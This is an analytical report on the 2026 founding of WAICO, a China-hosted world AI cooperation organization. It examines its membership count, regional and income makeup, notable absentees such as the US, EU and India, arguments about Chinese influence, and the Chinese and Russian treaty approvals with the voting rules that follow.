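By mid-September Bangladesh was still an observer that had not signed the Agreement, and IANS still described Pax Silica as a decision it faced. On 1 September Shama Obayed Islam, the state minister for foreign affairs, said that Bangladesh followed a principle of "Bangladesh First" when it entered any multilateral body and would assess the benefits before deciding. The Daily Observer's *Bangladesh to review Mecca pact before joining* (2026) shows that she was talking about a different pact, the Mecca Agreement, but the principle would also justify delay on Pax Silica and WAICO.

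There is less evidence for the following months. In October the United Nations adopted a resolution on AI that Bangladesh had led, according to the Dhaka news site bdnews24.com (2026). This let Bangladesh take part in AI diplomacy without choosing between the two powers.

In November ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, a Pax Silica document on protecting sensitive technology. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) does not list Bangladesh among the signatories. The declaration creates five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Most of Pax Silica's 25 members did not sign it either, so Bangladesh's absence is weak evidence of whether it had joined the initiative. China later counted 38 founding members but did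 not list their names, so the count does not show whether Bangladesh had signed the Agreement. The last clear evidence of Bangladesh's position therefore dates from September, when it was an observer in WAICO and outside Pax Silica.

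## Later signatures and the countries that stayed out, August to December 2026

By mid-August 2026 China was saying that WAICO had 38 founding members, one more than the 37 countries known to have signed the Agreement. No official statement has named the 38th, and no government has announced a signature after 31 July.

### The figure of 38

The earliest known use of the figure is in the People's Daily, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, on 13 August. An English version, Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026), followed a day later. Bangladeshi newspapers were still using the older number at the start of the month. In a 2 August article on Dhaka's decision to become an observer, Manab Zamin counted 29 countries in the organization, and the Daily Observer wrote of 29 founding members.

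Two Chinese government bodies repeated the newer figure in November. Yicai's *我国正推动世界人工智能合作组织实体化运行进程* (2026) reports that Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, told a press conference on 3 November that 38 countries had joined as founding members. Guo Jiakun gave the same number at the foreign ministry on 9 November, which remains the latest official count. The three statements may well share one source, so the repetition does little to confirm the number.

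The simplest explanation is that a country signed without an announcement. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its notice of 31 July to report Liu Bin's group meeting and mentioned the signatures of Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica at the end. The ministry did not say that these were the only countries to sign since the ceremony, so the notice could be missing one that signed between 17 and 29 July, or late on the 31st.

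The difference could also depend on whether the first 29 signatories included China. If they were all foreign countries, adding China and the eight late signatories would give 38. But the wording of Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) places China among the 29, as the Russian reports do. Someone in Beijing may still have counted China twice, although the foreign ministry should know how many countries signed.

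Bangladesh could also account for the total of 38, since it announced its decision one day after the last known signatures. But its government described the country as an observer, and Xinhua had reported in July that countries became founding members by signing. To reach 38 this way, China would have had to count Bangladesh as a founding member even though it had signed nothing.

The People's Daily article does not show when the extra member joined. It says that WAICO was established with 38 founding members during the Shanghai conference, but the announced total was still 29 when the conference ended on 20 July. The figure of 38 seems to be a later total.

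### No announced signatures after July

Between 1 August and early December, no government announced that it had signed the Agreement. No report has emerged of a signature at the November APEC summit in Shenzhen, though it would have been a natural occasion for one because China was the host. China's own total also stayed at 38 from August to November.

This pause is weak evidence about how many countries wanted to join. If signature closed on 31 July, as Georgia's foreign ministry indicated, a country joining later would probably have to accede, and many treaties open accession only after signature closes or after the treaty enters into force. A government that decided to join in September could have spent the autumn getting domestic approval without any public sign of it.

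The official total of 38 could also stay fixed while the membership grew, because it counts founding members and a country that acceded later might not receive that title.

### The membership by region

Reuters' breakdown of the first signatories and the Chinese notice of 31 July together show the regional spread, though many of the countries remain unnamed.

| Region | Signed 16 July | Signed 30–31 July | Total |
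|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| Asia, including China | 13 | 3 | 16 |
| Europe, including Russia and Georgia | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 29 | 8 | 37 |

The table assumes that Reuters left China out of its 12 Asian countries. It places Georgia in Europe because Georgia belongs to the Council of Europe, although the UN's statisticians put it in Western Asia.

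Asia and Africa account for 29 of the 37 signatories, or nearly four-fifths. The late signatures changed the balance little, raising Africa's share from 34 to 35 per cent. Only 13 of Africa's 54 UN member states had signed, just under a quarter. The Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) describes the first signatories as coming from Asia, Africa, Latin America and Europe. That list does not include Oceania, and none of the late signatories came from there either.

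### Income and AI capacity

Reports with a clear basis name 23 of the 37 signatories, 15 from the first group and all eight of the late ones. Of the 23, the World Bank classed only Brunei and Russia as high-income in its 2025 classification. It classed Brazil, China, Kazakhstan, Serbia and several others as upper-middle-income. Ethiopia, Sudan, Tanzania and Togo are on the UN's list of least developed countries, and Laos was due to leave that list in November 2026. The unnamed signatories are mostly African, so the 37 as a whole are probably somewhat poorer than these 23.

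The gap in AI capacity is much wider than the gap in income. Xinhua reported that China's core AI industries were worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about US$175 billion) in 2025 and that the country had over 6,200 AI companies. The Chinese company Moonshot had recently released Kimi K3, which Global Times called the world's largest open-source model, with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Africa, which supplied more than a third of the signatories, has less than 1 per cent of the world's data centre capacity, according to an industry survey cited in the same article.

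No other named signatory has an AI industry close to China's in size, though Russia has its own language models, and Brazil and Indonesia have large digital economies. The members could pool local data and knowledge of local languages and needs, but most of the models, chips and training would have to come from the host or from outside the organization.

### Overlap with BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation

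Many of the first signatories belong to existing international groups, but few of the later ones do. Nine of the ten members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation are named signatories. So are at least six members of BRICS, a group of emerging economies that began with Brazil, Russia, India and China: Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran and Russia. South Africa would be a seventh if the Daily Observer was right to list it as an early member. India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates are not on any published list, although Egypt could be one of the unnamed African countries.

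Some countries belong to both groups, so 12 of the 23 named signatories are full members of at least one. Two more, Cuba and Vietnam, are only BRICS partners, a looser status than full membership. The other nine are neither full members of either group nor BRICS partners: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Laos, Serbia, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Venezuela.

Six of those nine signed in late July, so China could draw its first signatures largely from governments it already met at regular summits. Of the eight late signatories, only Iran is a full member of either group. This is some evidence that WAICO appeals to countries outside its political core, though the sample leaves out 14 of the first 29 signatories.

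### Governments that went to Shanghai without signing

The Shanghai government reported that official representatives of 102 countries and international organizations attended the conference. About 80 of these countries and organizations took part in the High-Level Meeting. Both totals include organizations such as the UN, so they do not show how many governments attended but declined to sign. If all 29 signatories were among the 102, fewer than 73 governments did so.

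The most prominent guests whose countries do not appear as signatories are Prime Ministers Hun Manet of Cambodia and Anutin Charnvirakul of Thailand. *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid, 2026) reports that both attended. Cambodia's absence would be surprising because it is one of China's closest partners in the region. Either country could be among the Asian signatories that no report has named. If they did stay out, neither government has publicly explained why.

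Georgia sent a minister to the July conference but did not sign until two weeks later, so attendance in July is a poor guide to a government's intentions. A government that appeared to have declined may only have been waiting for approval at home.

The regional breakdown in the AsiaOne report allows for at most one unnamed signatory from Europe, the Americas or Oceania. The United States, Canada, Britain, Australia and the members of the European Union are therefore almost certainly not among the signatories. Japan and South Korea do not appear in any list of names, and reporters who mentioned Cuba and Serbia would very likely have mentioned economies of that size.

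### The positions of the main absentees

None of the large countries that stayed out seems to have published an explanation for not signing. Their positions on AI and on China suggest likely reasons, though some are less certain than others.

The United States has stated its objections most explicitly. In September 2025, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to put AI under centralized control. US representatives again argued against heavy regulation at the UN dialogue in July 2026. Given these objections, the administration was unlikely to join a new international organization based in Shanghai. The United States and the EU have also restricted Chinese technology imports on national security grounds, according to Vaid.

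The United States stayed out of WAICO, but American officials were still willing to discuss AI with China directly. At the time of the conference, the two governments were preparing their first official talks on AI under President Trump. Bilateral talks let the United States raise particular risks with the only other country that builds comparable systems, without giving dozens of other countries a say.

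The EU has different objections to Chinese plans because it favours binding rules. Its AI Act already regulates AI systems sold in the bloc, and in 2024 it signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights. The EU has not published a position on the Agreement, but its policies suggest that an organization with few known obligations would offer it little it doesn't already have, and that joining would support a rival centre for technical standards. Serbia and Georgia both signed even though they were official candidates for EU membership.

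India is the most important absentee among developing countries. It joined Pax Silica in February 2026 and hosted a global AI summit in New Delhi the same month, so it has an alternative partner and its own claim to speak for the developing world. Indian commentary also shows unease about China's reach. After Bangladesh decided to become an observer, the Centre for Peace Studies in New Delhi wrote that the decision highlighted China's growing digital and technological presence.

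But India has joined a China-led institution before. It was a founding member of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank and is the bank's second-largest shareholder. Yet it has declined for years to endorse China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme in joint statements of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation. The bank gave India loans and a large block of votes, while nothing published about WAICO promises India comparable benefits.

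In his speech on 17 July, Xi answered the security argument by calling for countries to "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI", Vaid reported. He was criticizing the export and import controls that divide China from the main countries that stayed out. The organization cannot easily recruit those governments while China, its host, treats their policy as the problem.

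### A voice for developing countries

Supporters of WAICO argue that it gives poorer countries a say in decisions that a few rich states and companies would otherwise make for them. Xi presented its creation as a response to calls from the Global South. António Guterres said at the same event that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" and that every nation needed a say, according to Xinhua. He called WAICO a "natural development" of the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles Xi proposed in 2023.

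Independent evidence supports the complaint behind this argument. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a UN advisory body examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries, mainly in the global South, belonged to none of them. Only seven countries belonged to all seven. Most governments had no part in drafting the initiatives' rules, although companies that follow them sell AI products worldwide.

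By China's own account, however, WAICO supplements the UN, where developing countries already take part. In *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development*, Sun Xiaobo, who coordinates AI affairs at China's foreign ministry, described the UN as the main channel for governing AI (Sun, 2026). He said that China wanted developing countries to have more representation and a stronger voice, and he praised the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance and its new scientific panel. Every UN member can already take part in the dialogue, including the many that have not signed the Agreement.

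The organization could still be useful, because a smaller body with a permanent staff might attend to the needs of countries like Togo or Laos and run training programmes for them. A UN meeting of more than 190 states has little time for those needs and runs no such programmes. Joseph Muliaro Wafula, who directs a centre for AI training at a Kenyan university, said in CGTN's *Does AI Governance Need a “Circle of Friends”?* (2026) that his university and his country already belonged to a UN-supported network on AI capacity-building together with Fudan University, and that this would let the new cooperation move faster.

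Chen Zhimin, a vice-president of Fudan University, called the organization a major step forward that would raise the world's capacity to govern AI. His view is weaker as independent evidence because he heads the centre that organized the forum where he and Wafula spoke, and because CGTN is a Chinese state broadcaster. Golestan Sally Radwan, the chief digital officer of the UN Environment Programme, spoke warmly of the organization but told CGTN that participation so far was mainly between countries, and that she hoped the Programme would be invited.

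The signatories' own statements give the argument only modest support. Ethiopia's technology ministry said that membership reflected the country's "growing commitment to artificial intelligence, digital transformation and international technology cooperation", according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). The quoted statement does not mention exclusion from other bodies. Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, Kazakhstan's president, said that WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping global AI, but he also thanked China for its leadership.

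### An extension of Chinese influence

Critics see the growing membership as a sign of China's reach, and the Centre for Peace Studies made this argument about Bangladesh. China proposed the organization, hosts it and is running the preparations. It is also the only named signatory that can supply advanced AI on a large scale.

Technical standards are China's most plausible route to lasting influence, and they would not require any member to take orders from Beijing. Wang told the press conference in November that China would work with other parties to align AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards, Yicai reported. If members adopt specifications that Chinese companies already meet, those companies' products will fit into government systems with little adjustment, while competitors will have to adapt theirs. A ministry that later wanted to change supplier would also have to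 pay to replace connected systems.

Open-source models weaken that mechanism. A government that downloads a Chinese model can run it on its own machines, modify it, and keep using it even if relations with Beijing worsen. Wang also said that countries should build systems suited to their own cultures and needs. But many members lack the computers and engineers to do this alone, and they may turn to Chinese firms for both. WAICO has promised to teach the skills that members need to use open models independently.

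China's offers of help support both interpretations. It has announced 5,000 places in AI training and seminars for developing countries over five years, along with AI cooperation centres for six regional groups, including the African Union and the Arab League. It also plans to bring MAZU, an AI system that warns of extreme weather, to 30 countries. Danil Kerimi, who sits on an oversight committee of the World Intellectual Property Organization, told CGTN that he found the specific numbers exciting because China would have to meet them.

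The training pledge is modest. Its 5,000 places come to 1,000 a year, or seven or eight per country if spread evenly over the 134 countries of the Group of 77, the UN's main bloc of developing countries. That could help a small ministry, but it would not build a national AI industry or make a government dependent on China.

Countries also do not appear to need WAICO membership to receive this help. The Global Times article describes the training as open to developing countries in general. Its examples of Chinese AI in use include a fish and rice farming scheme in Cambodia, a mine in Thailand and MAZU at a port in Djibouti, and none of these countries is a named signatory. If non-members can get the same help, that help cannot fully explain why 37 governments signed, and China can gain influence through separate projects even if WAICO recruits no more countries.

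According to a New York Times commentary quoted in the same article, China treats its AI models as something "to be shared and commercialized to win friends". The People's Daily presented the line as praise for Chinese openness, but a critic could also cite it against China. Sharing technology can meet a need in Addis Ababa and also earn goodwill for Beijing, so evidence that members benefit does not count against the claim of influence.

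Disagreements inside the organization could show which of the two views is right. If African and Asian members can change a standard that China has proposed, or choose an official whom China opposes, they have influence there. If they cannot, a larger membership would mainly add weight to Chinese positions. WAICO had not reported any votes by early December.

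## From signature to legal commitment: China and Russia in November 2026

By early December 2026, 37 countries were known to have signed the Agreement, but only China and Russia were known to have approved it at home. No government has announced that the Agreement is in force, so probably no state was legally bound by it.

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, sets out a member's obligations in a commentary on the Agreement. A member must pay annual contributions, whereas a country that has only signed owes nothing yet. To leave, a member must give at least a year's written notice under Article 17, and it still owes any unpaid contributions.

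### China's ratification

The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which exercises many of the Chinese legislature's powers between its yearly sessions, voted on 6 November to ratify the Agreement. Xinhua's report on the closing session, *十四届全国人大常委会第二十五次会议在京闭幕* (2026), says that 154 members attended, enough for a quorum, but does not give the vote count.

Little has been published about what legislators heard before they voted. Zhao Leji, the committee's chairman, said in his closing speech that the Agreement was consistent with the basic principles of Chinese law. According to Xinhua's account of the speech (2026), he expected ratification to build political trust, bring countries' policies closer and widen practical cooperation. The account mentions no duties or costs. The government normally sends the committee an explanation with each treaty, but neither report describes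 one, so it is not known whether members discussed money.

The Chinese government could not have told legislators exactly what membership would cost. Under Article 9, as Magliveras describes it, WAICO's Council will set each member's contribution, and the Council does not exist yet. It will start from the cost-sharing classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for postal services, which has ten classes plus one for the least developed countries. It may also consider a member's level of development and ability to pay. Like China's legislators, those in other countries will have to approve a duty to pay without knowing the amount if they vote before the Council meets.

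The decision, as 北京日报 printed it, contains no reservation or declaration limiting what China accepts. When China ratified the convention that set up the International Organization for Mediation (IOMed), a Hong Kong body for settling disputes, in 2025, it declared that it would not bring its World Trade Organization disputes there (IOMed, 2025). The lack of a similar declaration here suggests that Beijing saw nothing in the Agreement it needed to exclude, which is unsurprising since China proposed the treaty.

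A commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Economic Daily, *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), presented the vote as proof of commitment, arguing that AI governance could not wait and that China had responded as fast as it could, in under four months. The vote came 113 days after Wang Yi signed, which is quick for a multilateral treaty but looks fairly normal for an institution that China hosts. China's legislature moved faster on the IOMed convention, approving it within about a month of the signing on 30 May 2025, while the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank's treaty took 128 days in 2015.

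Under China's 1990 law on treaty procedure, after the committee votes, the president ratifies the treaty on the basis of its decision, and the foreign ministry then deposits the formal document with the depositary. No report gives a date for the deposit. If China is the depositary, as seems likely, the foreign ministry would only need to file its own government's document.

On 9 November, the Chinese official Guo Jiakun told reporters that China had been the first to ratify, according to 曹 and 孙. Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reported the same that day.

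### Russia's acceptance

On 18 November, twelve days after the Chinese vote, Russia's official legal portal published a government resolution, signed by Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin, that accepts the Agreement and instructs the foreign ministry to notify the Chinese government. Kazakov linked the decision to an earlier remark by Maria Zakharova, the ministry's spokeswoman, that AI would become another area of cooperation between Moscow and Beijing.

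In Russia, acceptance follows a different domestic procedure from ratification. The 1995 federal law on international treaties allows the government to accept treaties concluded in its own name on matters within its powers. It can do so by resolution, without a vote in either chamber of parliament. The Agreement is such a treaty, since the July order quoted by Парламентская газета instructed the digital ministry to sign "on behalf of the Government of the Russian Federation". None of the November reports mentions a parliamentary vote.

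Under the same law, only parliament can ratify certain treaties, which it does by passing a federal law. These include treaties on defence and treaties that require changes to federal laws. They also include treaties by which Russia joins an international organization, if that organization takes over some of the state's powers or its decisions legally bind Russia.

By choosing acceptance, the Russian government indicated that it did not place the Agreement in any of these categories. Article 3 supports this view on defence, because it limits WAICO to civilian AI. It is less clear whether the Agreement allows binding decisions. Magliveras suggests that WAICO might one day produce binding principles on AI regulation without a new treaty. Russia's choice is evidence that at least one signatory does not expect the Council to have that power, except on internal matters such as contributions. But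 the government also had a practical reason to prefer this reading, because it avoided a parliamentary procedure.

The route also affects the treaty's rank in Russian law. The constitution gives international treaties priority over ordinary laws, but the Supreme Court said in 2003 that a treaty Russia accepts without passing a federal law prevails only over lower-level rules issued by the body that concluded the treaty. If the Agreement conflicted with a Russian statute on AI, a Russian court would probably apply the statute, although Russia would still have to meet its obligations to the other members.

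Russia's consent takes effect internationally only when its notice reaches the other side, and there is no report that the foreign ministry has sent it. The resolution settled only Russia's position, though Sostav.ru wrote that the government had "approved the creation" of the organization, which could give the impression that WAICO had just come into being.

### Approval in the other signatories

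If China was the first to ratify, as it claims, no other signatory had done so by 9 November. Russia's acceptance is the only one reported since then. Other governments may have started procedures too, but cabinet papers and bills in committee do not usually make international news. It is therefore unclear whether any of the six countries below has sent the Agreement for approval.

Their constitutions and treaty laws do show who would have to decide.

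| Country | Signed | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 16 July | Both houses of Congress, after which the president ratifies |
| Georgia | 31 July | Parliament |
| Indonesia | 16 July | Parliament or the president, depending on the treaty's content |
| Kazakhstan | 16 July | Parliament for the weightier treaties, otherwise the president or government |
| Pakistan | 16 July | The federal cabinet |
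| Vietnam | 31 July | The National Assembly, the president or the government, depending on the treaty |

Pakistan has the shortest approval process. Its constitution does not require a parliamentary vote on treaties, so the cabinet can approve the Agreement at an ordinary meeting. Parliament would have a role only if Pakistan had to change its laws to carry out the treaty, and nothing known about the Agreement seems to require that.

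Brazil's ratification process is probably the longest. The president sends a treaty to Congress, where the Chamber of Deputies and then the Senate vote on it before the president ratifies it. This often takes more than a year. Brazil also held a general election in October 2026, and a new Congress takes office in February 2027, so an early vote was unlikely. The delay is a poor measure of the government's interest. Brazil appears to have sent a cabinet minister to the July signing, since a photo caption in Brasil de Fato lists Esther Dweck, the minister of management and innovation in public services, among the representatives there.

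Georgia's constitution requires parliament to ratify any treaty by which the country joins an international organization. Ratification can take a long time. Georgia signed another AI treaty, the Council of Europe's convention, but nearly two years later no country had ratified it, according to Magliveras.

In the other three countries, the procedure depends on how the government classifies the Agreement. Indonesia's treaty law of 2000 requires an act of parliament for treaties on subjects such as defence, sovereignty and new legal rules, and allows a presidential regulation for the rest. The Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that this list was incomplete and that parliament must also approve treaties with broad effects on people's lives or heavy costs for the state. A modest annual contribution would probably not count as a heavy cost. Kazakhstan's rules on which treaties need parliament's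 approval are similar to Russia's, so its government could also argue that parliament need not vote.

Under Vietnam's constitution, the National Assembly decides on membership of "important" international organizations. Vietnam could treat WAICO as important because of China's role in it, or as a technical body that it can join with the approval of the president or government. The choice would show how much political weight Hanoi gives to its membership.

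### One more approval may be enough

According to Magliveras, Article 15 requires only three ratifications for the Agreement to enter into force. It needs one more if Russia's acceptance counts and its notice has arrived, or two if only ratifications in the strict sense count.

Acceptance most likely counts, since Russia would have had little reason to choose a form of consent that the Agreement did not allow. Magliveras may have used "ratifications" as shorthand for every form of consent, as lawyers often do.

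There are 35 other known signatories, so the third approval could come at almost any time, and a decision by Pakistan's cabinet would be enough. The Agreement might not take effect that day, because many treaties add a waiting period, often 30 days, between the last necessary approval and entry into force. Magliveras does not say whether this one does.

The third approval will also matter to countries that have not signed. Article 10 opens membership to all states and sets no criteria, but the Council must approve each application. The Council cannot exist until the Agreement enters into force, so a country that missed the signing period probably cannot join before then, even if China welcomes it. This helps explain why no government has announced since July that it is joining. If governments have been waiting for the Agreement to enter into force, several could apply soon afterwards.

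A low threshold helps the organization start quickly. But on the day the Agreement takes effect, WAICO could have three members and more than 30 signatories that have not yet become members. News reports will probably describe it as an organization of 38 countries, because that is the figure Chinese officials use, but only members count under the Agreement's voting rules.

### Voting with very few members

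The Council is the decision-making body, and two-thirds of the members must be present for it to act. It decides by consensus, but if every effort to reach consensus fails, Article 7 allows two-thirds of the members present and voting to decide.

Magliveras warns that these rules work badly in a very small organization. With three members, two would be a quorum, and Magliveras calculates that a single vote in favour could carry a decision. This could happen only if the other member present abstained, because one vote out of two is less than two-thirds. If nobody abstains, the smallest numbers are as follows.

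| Members | Needed for a quorum | Fewest votes to carry a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 7 | 5 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 |
| 37 | 25 | 17 |

For 29 members, Magliveras gives 13 votes instead of 14, apparently by rounding down.

Even with this correction, the concern about a small Council is reasonable. If China, Russia and one other country were the only members, China and Russia could outvote the third whenever the Council failed to reach consensus. The early Council will adopt financial regulations and rules of procedure and set the scale of contributions. Countries that ratify a year later would have to accept those decisions or persuade the Council to change them.

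China has good reason not to use this advantage. It has presented WAICO as a body that gives developing countries a voice, and that claim would be less credible if two large powers settled the budget before most signatories had joined. The Council could also limit itself to temporary rules until more members join. Governments that want a say in the first decisions still have a reason to ratify early.

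Magliveras also warns that, in the longer term, if the organization does not grow much beyond three members, some may consider leaving and its future would be in doubt. The signatories' domestic procedures are likely to cause some delay, so a small membership in early 2027 would not yet be a sign of failure. Those procedures would be a weaker explanation if membership were still small two or three years later.

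### Preparations for the start of work

The Agreement creates only two main bodies, the Council and a Secretariat, although the Council may set up others. The Council will elect a chairperson at its yearly plenary session, taking fair geographical balance into account. The Secretariat will presumably handle the daily work in Shanghai.

As of early December, no one had announced a head of the Secretariat, a budget or a date for the Council's first meeting. Neither Guo's briefing on 9 November nor the Economic Daily commentary six days later mentioned a working secretariat. China may already have assigned staff or found an office in Shanghai, but any staff would be working for the host government or a preparatory team until the Agreement takes effect.

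IOMed started faster, opening in Hong Kong in October 2025, less than five months after its convention was signed. By early December 2026, almost as much time had passed since WAICO's signing, and it had not announced an opening. The comparison is somewhat unfair to WAICO, because China had set up a preparatory office for IOMed in Hong Kong in 2023, more than two years before the IOMed signing.

Funding should not delay the start for long. Article 9 allows WAICO to supplement members' contributions with funds from governments, international organizations, companies and individuals, and with revenue from cooperative projects. The Council must approve outside contributions, which must not distort the organization's aims. China could therefore pay most of the early costs while other signatories complete their approvals. That would spare poorer members a large initial bill, but it would make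 WAICO dependent on its host.
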